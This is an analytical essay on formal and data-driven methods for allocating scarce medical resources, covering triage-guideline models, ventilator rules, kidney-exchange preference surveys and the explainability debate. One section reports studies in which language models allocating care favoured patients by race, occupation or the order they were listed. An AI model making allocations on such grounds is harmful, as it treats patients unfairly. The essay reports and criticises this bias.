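The description would need a finer scale, since two levels of harm cannot distinguish a patient with six months to live from one with six years. It would also need separate scores for each patient, because a total can hide one patient's severe loss. JEREMY, the program the Andersons abandoned, was better suited to allocation in one respect, because it took into account everyone an action would affect.

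The Andersons also want future versions of the system to compare more than two actions and to consider whether an action could wait. In liver allocation, this would mean comparing a transplant for C today with one in a year. A, who has six months to live, would benefit from this comparison, but the designers would still have to decide how much A's urgency should count.

The hardest addition is justice, the fourth principle. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues left it for future work, hoping that bioethicists might agree about it. Sixteen years later Meier and colleagues left it out of METHAD because they found no such agreement. Libertarian, communitarian, egalitarian and utilitarian theories give different accounts of a fair distribution, and national health systems combine them differently. Even people who share a theory can calculate fairness in different ways. METHAD's users therefore have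 to resolve any conflict between one patient's treatment and the needs of others on their own.

Scoring justice from −2 to +2 would not avoid this disagreement, because anyone scoring the decision to give the liver to A would first have to decide whether need or benefit is the fairer rule. The training cases would need agreed answers to the same question. Developers could instead use past committee decisions or public preferences, but the system would then learn what those people chose, whether or not they had good reasons.

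If a system did include justice and kept its arguments as Baum and colleagues propose, it could show patient B which principle had put C first and how strongly each consideration had counted, rather than only a number. But its designers would have to choose a theory of justice before training it, and B might reject that theory.

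## Does a formal model of a triage guideline explain its decisions?

Researchers can also apply formal methods to rules that doctors have already agreed on. In a 2021 paper for the Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium, three computer scientists at the University of Bremen rewrote the German and Austrian guidelines for allocating intensive care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic as small formal models. They called this surrogate modelling because a simple model stands in for a decision process that is harder to follow. They concluded that the method makes triage decisions transparent and explainable, and even that it "ensures ethical decision-making in healthcare".

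The models let anyone trace how a patient ends up in intensive care or on a general ward. But the paper's findings about the two countries are much weaker, because most of them follow from numbers and cut-offs that the researchers chose.

### The two guidelines

In *Decisions on the allocation of intensive care resources*, Marckmann, Neitzke and colleagues (2020) set out the German procedure on behalf of eight medical societies. Doctors first check whether the patient needs intensive care, for example because the lungs are failing. They then estimate the prospect of success, meaning the chance of surviving the current illness with intensive care, and check that the patient consents. They compare patients only if there are too few beds, and then give priority to those more likely to survive. They may not rank anyone by age, social characteristics or disability.

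ÖGARI, the Austrian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, published its guideline, *Allokation intensivmedizinischer Ressourcen aus Anlass der Covid-19-Pandemie*, in March 2020. Under the guideline, doctors should admit only patients with a reasonable chance of surviving intensive care, and should put people without other illnesses ahead of those whose conditions worsen the outlook. They may end treatment that is hopeless or has become disproportionate. A form at the end has boxes for conditions such as severe heart failure and dementia, but doesn't assign points to them.

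Both documents are short, and the German one already includes a flowchart, so a surrogate could add less here than it could for a neural network.

### Entropy and the 96% assumption

The researchers turned each guideline into a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to a final decision. To measure how informative the questions were, they used entropy, the average uncertainty about an answer, in bits:

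H(X) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of answer xᵢ. If half the patients get a yes and half a no, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If everyone gets the same answer, the entropy is 0.

The paper gives an entropy of 0.24 in both countries for the question of whether intensive care has a prospect of success. The researchers assumed that the answer would be yes for 96% of patients, because that was the reported survival rate for COVID-19. The entropy follows from that assumption: −0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04 = 0.24. It would be the same for any guideline with this question and this assumption.

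The assumption is also a poor one for intensive care, since most people who catch the virus never need it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) reports that 543 of 807 ventilated patients in New York died. That is a survival rate of 33%, which would give an entropy of 0.91. We also can't tell from any survival rate how many patients doctors would judge to have a *sufficient* prospect, because that depends on the threshold they use.

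The second measure is information gain:

IG(T, a) = H(T) − H(T | a)

T is the final decision, and H(T | a) is the average uncertainty about it that remains after question a is answered. The paper gives a gain of 0.76 for the prospect question in the German tree and 0.75 in the Austrian one. The researchers took the small difference as a sign that a question's position in the process affects how informative it is.

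Neither figure can be an information gain on this definition, because an answer cannot remove more uncertainty than it contains, which here is 0.24 bits. The published figures seem to come from subtracting 0.24 from another entropy. The first question in the German tree has an entropy of 1, and 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. In the Austrian model, 56% of patients pass the health assessment, which gives an entropy of 0.99, and 0.99 − 0.24 = 0.75. If the researchers calculated the gains this way, the difference between them comes from randomly generated patients. If four of 100 patients had no prospect of success and the German tree admitted 39 of the other 96, the question about prospect of success would have an information gain of about 0.03 bits.

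Even the difference in where the two trees place the prospect of success is doubtful. The researchers put it near the start of the German tree but after admission in the Austrian one, because they equated it with the Austrian grounds for ending treatment. Yet ÖGARI lists the short-term chance of survival first among its criteria for admission.

### A hundred invented patients

To compare the trees' decisions, the researchers randomly generated 100 patients. They assumed every patient met the basic conditions for intensive care, including needing it and consenting to it, and then added up each patient's health data into a score. The German model, which required more than 20 of 40 points for intensive care, admitted 39% of the patients. The Austrian model, which required more than 15 of 31, admitted 56%.

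Neither guideline contains such a total or cut-off, and the scores run in the wrong direction. Here are two more invented patients, scored under the German model:

| Health fact | Range | Patient D | Patient E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened severity of illness | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| Organ failure (SOFA score) | 0–24 | 8 | 17 |
| Positive COVID-19 test | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of other illnesses | 0–5 | 0 | 4 |
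| Frailty | 1–9 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | **1–40** | **12** | **30** |
| **Model's decision** | | **General ward** | **Intensive care** |

The SOFA score rates failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, so a high score is bad. Marckmann and colleagues list organ failure, serious other illnesses and frailty as signs of a *poor* prospect of success. In a shortage, a German doctor would therefore put D ahead of E, and so would an Austrian one. ÖGARI's *ICU-Triage im Falle von Ressourcen-Mangel* (2020), a more detailed procedure published nine days after the guideline, associates a SOFA score of 15 or more with a death rate of about 80% and treats frailty above 4 as critical.

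The researchers had already assumed that all 100 patients needed intensive care, so the score must have served some purpose other than measuring need. The model therefore can't be defended by saying that sicker patients need intensive care more, or that a patient with very little organ failure may not need it at all. Frailty doesn't measure need in any case, since a frail person with a broken wrist doesn't need intensive care.

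The gap between 39% and 56% is no more reliable. If every value in each range were equally likely, the German rule would admit 50% of patients on average and the Austrian rule about 52%, so most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers generated their patients. The gap also depends on the cut-offs. On the same assumption, raising either cut-off by one point would lower expected admissions by four percentage points, so an Austrian cut-off of 19 instead of 15 would remove nearly the whole gap.

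The models also leave out the number of beds. The German comparison between patients depends on who else needs a bed, but the model assesses each patient alone. If a hospital had 30 free beds for these 100 people, both models would admit too many and neither could choose among them. The researchers suggest that the difference in admissions could mean lives saved or lost, but their data don't show who would survive with or without intensive care.

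### What the unpaired states prove

The researchers also modelled each guideline as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states (Pr), a set of actions (Act), and arrows (→) showing which actions lead from one state to another. For example, the action "no consent" might lead from the state "awaiting consent" to the state "general ward".

Computer scientists compare such systems by looking for a bisimulation. This is a relation R that pairs states of one system with states of the other so that each can match whatever its partner does. Whenever R pairs P with Q, two conditions must hold for every action μ:

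1. If μ leads from P to some P′, it also leads from Q to some Q′ that R pairs with P′.
2. If μ leads from Q to some Q′, it also leads from P to some P′ that R pairs with Q′.

Two systems are bisimilar if a bisimulation pairs their starting states. This is stricter than requiring the same sequences of actions. Suppose one hospital assesses a patient and can then either admit or refuse them. Another sends each patient to one of two rooms during the assessment, and staff can only admit in the first room and only refuse in the second. Both hospitals can produce the sequences "assess, admit" and "assess, refuse", but they are not bisimilar because only the first can still choose between admitting and refusing after the assessment.

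The Bremen team found four pairs of matching states and had states left over in the German system. They inferred that the two triage systems behave differently. But failing to build one relation does not show that every other relation would fail. The leftover states do not prove a difference either, because a bisimulation may pair one state with several. For example, one model could have a single state, "in intensive care", with an arrow labelled "reassess" that leads back to it. A second model could have two states, "odd day" and "even day", with "reassess" leading from each to the other. Pairing the single state with both of the others gives a bisimulation.

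A proper proof would start with every possible pair of states and cross out any pair in which one state can take an action that the other cannot match. Crossing out one pair may make others fail, so the check has to be repeated until no more pairs can be crossed out. If the pair of initial states has been crossed out by then, no bisimulation exists. These systems are small enough that the check could be done by hand.

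The conclusion may still be true. If German doctors can check the prospect of success at a point where Austrian doctors cannot, that difference alone could prove it. But the difference would not explain the admission figures. If a patient has to pass every check to get a bed, the order of the checks does not affect who gets in, so two systems can fail the test for bisimilarity and still admit the same people.

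### The link to ethics

The researchers acknowledge that they supplied the link between the models and ethical principles themselves. They also say that they were not qualified to judge whether the triage process was fair, and that synthetic data are unsuitable for judging this. A method with these limits seems unlikely to ensure ethical decisions.

They also misread the guidelines when they write that neither mentions transparency or explainability as essential. Marckmann and colleagues call for transparent criteria and want doctors to communicate decisions transparently to patients and relatives. ÖGARI wants everyone affected to be able to follow how doctors reached a decision.

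A better test of the surrogate models would have been to give the same cases to them and to doctors applying the guidelines, and count how often they agreed. Without such a test, a path through the tree explains only what the model did. Patient D could learn that 12 points fell short of the cut-off, but a doctor who followed the German guideline would never have turned D away for that reason.

Surrogates also go out of date. Austria's intensive care societies had replaced the guideline with a joint position, FASIM's *Allokation knapper intensivmedizinischer Ressourcen* (2020), months before the Bremen paper appeared.

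### Ventilator rules learned from hospital records

Grand-Clément and colleagues instead used decision trees to find a better rule. They studied 807 patients who had needed ventilators at three hospitals in the Bronx in the spring of 2020. They modelled the course of the illness as a Markov decision process, in which a patient moves between states of health with probabilities that depend on what doctors do. In the simplest version, a state consists of the patient's SOFA score and whether it is rising or falling. Doctors make a triage decision when the patient first needs a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours on it.

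A computer can find the best decisions by working backwards from the last one:

vₜ(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here vₜ(s) is the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for a patient in state s. It is the cost c of the best action a, plus the expected cost of whatever state s′ comes next. The costs reflect moral choices. Survival has a cost of 1 and death a cost of 100, and each further period on a ventilator adds 10%. The cost of a death is a third lower if doctors withheld or withdrew the ventilator. The researchers tried other values and found the results stable over a wide range.

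Solving this equation gives a separate decision for every state, which can produce a policy that nobody could follow at a bedside. The researchers therefore required the decisions at each stage to form a small tree, so that all patients who reach the same end point of the tree get the same treatment. The algorithm fits a tree to the last stage, recalculates the expected costs with that tree in place, and then moves back a stage. It doesn't find the best unrestricted policy and then fit trees to it, because the early decisions in that policy are best only if the later ones stay as they are, and the trees change the later ones.

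The resulting rule can be stated in one sentence. Once ventilators run out, new patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more do not get one, and patients already on one lose it if they score 10 or more at a later check. Severe organ failure counts against a patient under this rule, as it does in the two guidelines but not in the Bremen model.

The researchers simulated the epidemic 100 times with different limits on the number of ventilators, assuming that 99% of patients who were refused one would die. Even with a ventilator for everyone, 543 patients had died. These are the averages with 180 ventilators:

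| Rule | Deaths | Deaths due to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 568.5 | 25.5 |
| Learned tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| New York State guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |

The tree prevented about nine more deaths than the state's official guideline, or 22% of the deaths due to the shortage. The guideline, which experts wrote in 2015 for disasters in general, did hardly better than first-come, first-served. More than 40% of the patients it turned away at the first decision would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 33% of all patients, so picking patients at random would have been better at that stage.

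Adding more information about the patients did not help. A tree that also used age turned away about 234 patients on average instead of 192, and more people died. A tree that included other illnesses and demographic data performed about as well as the one that used SOFA alone. Illnesses such as diabetes are more common in deprived communities, so a rule that counted them could worsen existing inequalities. In this case, hospitals could have left them out without causing more deaths.

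The evidence is limited because the Bronx hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so all the refusals are simulated. The simulation also used the same patients from whom the researchers had learned the rule, and they warn that the rule would need new data for any other disease. Still, the researchers used real outcomes to compare how well the rules met a stated goal, and could show where the official guideline went wrong.

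*Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic* also used hospital records, comparing ten policies for deciding whether to end one patient's treatment in favour of another's. The best score-based policy lowered intensive care mortality by up to 18 percentage points, and score-based policies did better than following Germany's former ban on ending treatment for this purpose.

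*Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* reports that applying a French protocol to 225 patients would have caused 32 avoidable deaths among those who lost priority. The freed beds would have gone to 92 others, 60 of whom would have survived, for a net gain of 28 lives. Someone who thinks doctors must not abandon a patient they are already treating could accept these numbers and still reject the protocol.

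### Checking rules for errors

Formal models can also reveal faults in a set of rules before anyone uses it. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, check ethical rules with fuzzy Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of places joined by transitions. Here each place holds a statement, such as "the risk is high", and each transition stands for a rule that derives one statement from others. In a *fuzzy* net, a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1, and each rule has a certainty factor. The computer calculates a conclusion's value by multiplying the lowest value among the rule's conditions by the certainty factor.

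By following every route through the net, a computer can look for four kinds of error:

- **Incompleteness:** a rule needs a fact that nothing supplies, or leads to a conclusion that nothing uses.
- **Inconsistency:** the same facts lead to contradictory conclusions.
- **Circularity:** a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point.
- **Redundancy:** a rule repeats another or adds nothing to it.

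Their example adapts the MedEthEx dilemma to a care robot whose patient refuses medicine, so it is not about allocation. The robot rates the severity of the patient's illness and the patient's mental condition, works out the risk of harm, and then either accepts the refusal or tries again, immediately or later. The rules passed all four checks.

Dyoub and Lisi then compared them with a reference model representing the views of experts in the field. This revealed that the robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, along with a rule that depended on them. After adding both, the researchers ran two test cases. In one, a severe illness (0.9) and a poor mental condition (0.8) had to make "high risk" more than 0.7 true. The result was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the rules passed. In the other, "try again later" also had to exceed 0.7, but came out at 0.64. (By the paper's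 own formula it should be 0.51, because a second certainty factor applies, but the rules fail either way.)

These checks are only as good as the reference model. If a patient is severely ill but in good mental condition, both the robot's rules and the experts' version call for trying again later. MedEthEx, however, would accept a refusal from any patient whose decision is fully autonomous. A computer can verify that the robot's rules are complete and consistent, but it cannot determine from the net which system properly respects the patient.

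### Gaps in triage rules

A completeness check would have caught an omission in the Bremen model. As the paper describes the German cut-off, patients with fewer than 20 points go to the general ward and those with more than 20 go to intensive care. This leaves no decision for patients with exactly 20. If all values were equally likely, about four patients in 100 would have that score.

The Austrian procedure has a more serious gap. ÖGARI rejects age as an independent criterion and argues in its notes that age affects the prognosis only in combination with frailty and other illnesses. If doctors know nothing else about their patients, it considers a random choice easier to justify than a choice by age. But the main text requires doctors under heavy pressure to count old age, such as being over 85, as a risk factor for death. It is unclear whether a fit 87-year-old without other illnesses should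 lose priority. A programmer would have to ask ÖGARI before writing the rule, and so would a careful doctor before applying it.

People can find such problems by reading the guidelines, without a formal model. Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, compared 21 triage guidelines from 13 countries this way, including the German and Austrian ones. They found contradictions within individual guidelines and little or no advice on what to do when criteria conflict. The guidelines also differed from each other, with nine excluding some patients outright on medical grounds and six advising against doing so.

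This kind of reading may be enough for documents of a few pages. Formal checks become more useful as rules multiply and interact, as in the British liver score, which has separate formulas for cancer patients.

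## Can a system learn moral priorities from people?

The scores and triage rules described so far took their priorities mainly from committees, doctors and researchers. Another proposal is to learn them from the public. Researchers would show many people pairs of imaginary patients, record which patient they choose, estimate the weights behind those choices, and build the weights into the program that allocates organs. The American lung score drew on a similar exercise within the transplant community, though a committee set the final weights.

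In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues surveyed people about their moral priorities and applied the results in a simulated kidney exchange. Kidney exchanges help patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood type. In a swap between two such pairs, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. Three or more pairs can also exchange in a ring. A computer searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. When several sets would help the same number of patients, a standard program picks one arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use the public's priorities to break these ties.

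### From choices to weights

They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four features of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 people saying the policy ought to consider it and 10 saying it ought not to, although the survey had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), then general health (44 to 9). Having dependants came far behind (18 to 5), so the researchers kept only the first three.

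Each feature had two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If patients i and j have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the probability that a respondent chooses i is:

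P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices, with the highest score fixed at 1. Among patients with no other health problems, the 30-year-old heavy drinker scored 0.103 and the 70-year-old light drinker scored 0.070. The model therefore predicts that about 60% of people would choose the younger of these two patients (0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070)).

These scores measure how widely people agree rather than how strongly they feel. Suppose 99% of people would choose a 30-year-old over a 31-year-old because nothing else separated the two. The younger patient's score would be 99 times as high, though hardly anyone would think that patient's claim was 99 times as strong. Freedman and colleagues give a similar warning about their highest-scoring patient, whose score is more than four times the runner-up's.

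### What the tie-break changed

The adapted program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring patients' personal features. It then chooses the set of that many transplants with the highest total score. Suppose two patients with type B blood each have a type A donor, and only one pair is available to swap with them. One of the two must wait, and their scores determine which. But the program never passes over two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient, because the survey did not ask people to compare one patient with two.

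The researchers simulated five years of an exchange 20 times. The standard and adapted programs both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard program treated the eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the top-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. A rule that only breaks ties can therefore greatly affect an individual patient's chance of a match. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. The other pairs usually found a match under either program.

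The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, so the exact weights made little difference. This helps because a survey can establish an order more reliably than precise weights. But people can still object to the order, especially since age affected it most. Critics could make the same charge of age discrimination that ended the American kidney committee's 2011 proposal. The respondents were also 37 on average, much closer in age to the younger imaginary patients than to the older ones. Freedman and colleagues present the weights as a proof of concept and advise against using them in a real exchange without input from patients, donors and medical experts.

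### Correcting for mistakes

Some respondents may have misjudged the facts. For example, they may have passed over patients with skin cancer in remission because they wrongly believed that it usually returns and kills. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a fuller method that tries to correct for such mistakes by predicting how people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Philosophers call someone who meets this standard an ideal observer.

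Researchers first survey the public, doctors and hospital administrators about which patient features should and should not count. They remove duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists consider relevant, then have new respondents check the list. People then choose between patients whose features conflict, or flip a coin, which helps show which differences they consider too small to matter. Researchers use machine learning to fit a model to each person's choices and test it on new cases. They can combine the individual models into one for the group in several ways, but it is not clear which is best.

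The corrections deal with three kinds of error:

- **Ignorance:** researchers give people different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. If people stop counting skin cancer against patients once they learn the prognosis, the system should use the informed answer.
- **Confusion:** researchers vary the number of features from three to six to nine. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine to consider, the person may have been overwhelmed.
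- **Bias:** researchers leave out features that most people reject, such as race, gender, religion and wealth. They then check whether, say, Black patients still do worse than similar white patients because of a stand-in such as a postcode, and adjust the model if so.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections, and each requires a judgement that cannot be derived from the data. They concede that confusion is hard to distinguish from reasonable sensitivity to context. Somebody also has to decide which facts to give respondents, because learning about the inherited risk of alcoholism might make people more lenient towards drinkers, while learning about relapse might make them harsher.

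### What kind of reasons the system can give

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the system to advise doctors, not replace them. They describe a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. A model trained on the surgeon's own choices in hundreds of cases could predict what the surgeon would say when rested and well informed. If the prediction differed from the surgeon's first thought, the surgeon would have a reason to reconsider or call a colleague.

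Such a system can also report which features led to its answer. Freedman and colleagues fitted a second version of their model with a separate weight for each feature. Being 70 rather than 30 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. (The published table seems to list some of the scores against the wrong patients, but these are the values that fit the model.) An exchange could truthfully tell a 70-year-old light drinker who lost a tie-break to a 30-year-old heavy drinker that the people surveyed gave more weight to age than to drinking.

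The patient could accept this and still ask why age should count at all. The system cannot provide a reason, because it has learned only what people did. If the respondents had penalized patients for their race, and the researchers had kept race as a variable, the model would have estimated a weight for race just as accurately.

The weights also only partly show what people were thinking. Someone who favours younger patients may care about age itself or about the years of life a transplant would add. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that features at least sometimes correspond to people's reasons, and suggest experiments that vary life expectancy separately from age to find out which matters.

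### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* The interviewees imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which patient features should count, then talked through three choices between two patients. The first choice set two features that the interviewee cared about against each other. The other two were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had often changed their minds about them.

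Half of the interviewees used cut-offs or otherwise did not treat a feature as a simple sliding scale. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Some thought waiting time mattered only after about five years, when they believed dialysis became more dangerous. Others counted dependants only if the patient or the children were young. Many said that adding up weighted features came closest to their approach, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

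A model that adds up fixed weights will misrepresent such people. Suppose someone gives great weight to a first child and none to a second. A model that gives every child the same weight may choose a parent of two over a parent of one who would live longer with the kidney, while that person would choose the parent of one. Freedman and colleagues' first set of scores avoids this problem by scoring every combination of features separately. This is practical only for a few features, since eight features with five values each would produce 390,625 combinations.

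People also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some gave priority to patients who had waited longer because they took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some because of the suffering already endured, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in turn. A model could predict all of their choices correctly without distinguishing between these reasons.

Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. A sample of 20 is too small to show how common any of this is, and people may not describe their own thinking accurately, but the interviews do show that a weighted sum does not fit everyone. Most interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating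 kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

### Do people choose the same way twice?

Asking people each question only once cannot show whether they would give the same answer later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, that ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of kidney patients, in varying order so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

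In the second experiment, participants were on average at least 99% consistent on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On pairs that divided the group, they went against their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Careless clicks are unlikely to explain this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to the same question changed 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. Predictions for the least consistent people also tended to get worse with time after training.

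People's answers may change because they are tired, and a system should ignore those changes. But if someone's answer changes because they have thought harder, the later one is probably better. Researchers often can't tell which has happened from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues want them to ask people for their reasons as well.

Unstable answers are a bigger problem for the surgeon's personal adviser than for a model of a whole community, because random changes in many people's answers may cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether the group's overall judgements stayed the same.

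### When language models choose

Instead of surveying people, a hospital could ask a language model, which has learned from human writing. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave several of them the 28 pairs from the kidney exchange survey. The models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients. But people gave age more weight than drinking, and many of the models did the reverse. Some models used only one feature. For example, the two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

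In the best result, further training on human choices raised a language model's accuracy in predicting the choices of 132 people from 58% to 77%. But a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, so the language model had no advantage at this task.

In those tests the models rarely flipped a coin when they could, and people did so far more often. A newer paper, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), appears to show the opposite. It tested 12 models, including several released in spring 2026, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models had to allocate a kidney between two patients, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs before stopping. In an earlier study, 68% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. The models did so 9% of the time with reasoning and 25% without it, and mostly chose at random.

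In a related test, the models and the human participants rated a patient's responsibility for such behaviour almost identically, at 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models rated choosing on this basis as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Their written reasoning usually described the patient as responsible but gave priority to equal treatment, though such text may not show what produced the choice.

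Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to the design of the cases. The earlier patients often differed in several ways, which gave the models a basis for choosing. In the new cases, the patients differed in only one way, and most models did not act on that difference. Rewording the random option did not change the results.

In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) removed the random option. In October 2025 they had a GPT-5 model make 30,618 choices between patients competing for help such as a faster specialist appointment. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. Other things being equal, the model would choose an Indigenous patient over a white one about 81% of the time, and someone in a high-status job over a service worker only 31% of the time.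 It also chose the patient listed first in the prompt in 77% of cases.

Gandhi and Balas did not test people, but the vast majority of respondents in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys said race should not affect who gets a kidney. Even if someone could defend the model's pattern as help for disadvantaged groups, a hospital that wanted such a policy would have to adopt it openly, and nobody can defend a preference for the patient listed first.

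Wording affects other medical choices too. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about the next step in treating a rare disease. The models generally favoured equal distribution over greater need when a committee was making the decision. They gave more weight to the patient's welfare when a clinician was deciding, and to the patient's wishes when the patient was deciding.

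A language model's results on one test also do not predict its results on another. Earlier research found that commercial models tended to allocate more care than patients needed, but *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found no such general tendency across its dilemmas, one of which concerned intensive care. A language model's answers are therefore a poor substitute for asking the community.

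### Is morality a matter of majority opinion?

When a model's priorities differ from people's, the people are not automatically right. Most people would hold past drinking or smoking against a patient, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus that this is justified. Majorities have often been prejudiced, and a patient who loses out can fairly object that a rule may be wrong even if it is popular.

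Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that a survey alone cannot tell us which features really should count, and that even ideal observers might be mistaken. They still treat corrected public judgements as evidence about what is right. They also think the public has some claim to be heard, because it pays for public hospitals and may have valid concerns that experts miss.

This is a good reply as long as the survey is one input to deliberation and the people deliberating can reject its results. Suppose a transplant committee learns that two-thirds of the public would put former heavy drinkers second. It can ask why. Some interviewees thought past habits showed how well a patient would look after a new kidney, a prediction doctors can check against patient records. Others thought people should answer for what they had done. The committee would have to debate that claim on its merits, perhaps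 by testing it against other cases and principles, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It should also notice that nearly three in ten people preferred to leave the choice to chance.

The reply is weaker if a program applies the survey weights automatically. Nobody deliberates when the kidney exchange program breaks a tie, so the committee would have to examine the weights beforehand and be willing to change them when a patient raises an objection the survey did not cover.

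## Must an allocation system be explainable if a black box is more accurate?

A transplant committee can read the survey weights in the kidney exchange program and object to them, but it could not do this with a neural network that forecast survival from hundreds of facts about each patient. But if the network forecast survival more accurately than any formula the committee could read, using it would save lives. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not give up such accuracy for the sake of explanations.

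### The case for tested accuracy

London points out that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The evidence that these drugs help patients justifies prescribing them.

Explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. Researchers stopped a trial of two vitamin supplements early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed cancer and died more often than those who did not.

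Doctors' judgement is also hard to inspect. A doctor who decides whether a trial's results apply to an older patient with several illnesses relies on associations built up over years, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A model's predictions are at least easy to test and improve. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will be harmed by the extra errors. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that they bring patients some benefit in return.

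One well-known example seems to count against choosing a black box because it is more accurate. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used it to decide who could do without intensive care would have put those patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma.

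London replies that the network was wrong only when used for a purpose it had not been tested for. Being able to read the weight might even encourage people to mistake an association for a cause. London would therefore limit each system to tasks for which it has proved accurate, compare it with current practice in trials, and keep checking it afterwards.

These conditions are harder to meet in allocation than in reading X-rays. Forecasts of survival without a transplant come from the records of patients who were waiting under the old rule. A new ranking changes who gets an organ early and who is left waiting, so accuracy on old records is a weaker guarantee of accuracy under the new ranking.

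### What the patients who lose out are owed

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that London's position is a poor fit for scarce treatments. Prescribing lithium to one patient doesn't normally take it away from another, but a patient passed over for a liver may die. Accurate forecasts help to produce good results overall. The patients who lose out are also owed a fair procedure, which in the view of Rueda and colleagues requires three things that a black box threatens:

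- Accountability. If a ranking contributes to a death, people need to trace the steps that led to it and find out who was responsible.
- Avoidance of bias. The designers of a liver network can leave out ethnicity, occupation and place of residence, but the network may pick them up indirectly from a combination of clinical facts, and nobody could measure how much they counted.
- Openness about grounds. Patients who rank low may feel entitled to ask what the ranking was based on.

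Some bias can be detected without an explainable system, so the need to detect it is a weaker argument for explainability than it looks. Researchers exposed the bias in the American care-management software by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. That test works on any black box if the records are available, but it needs large groups, so it could not show that a forecast was unfair to one patient with a rare combination of illnesses.

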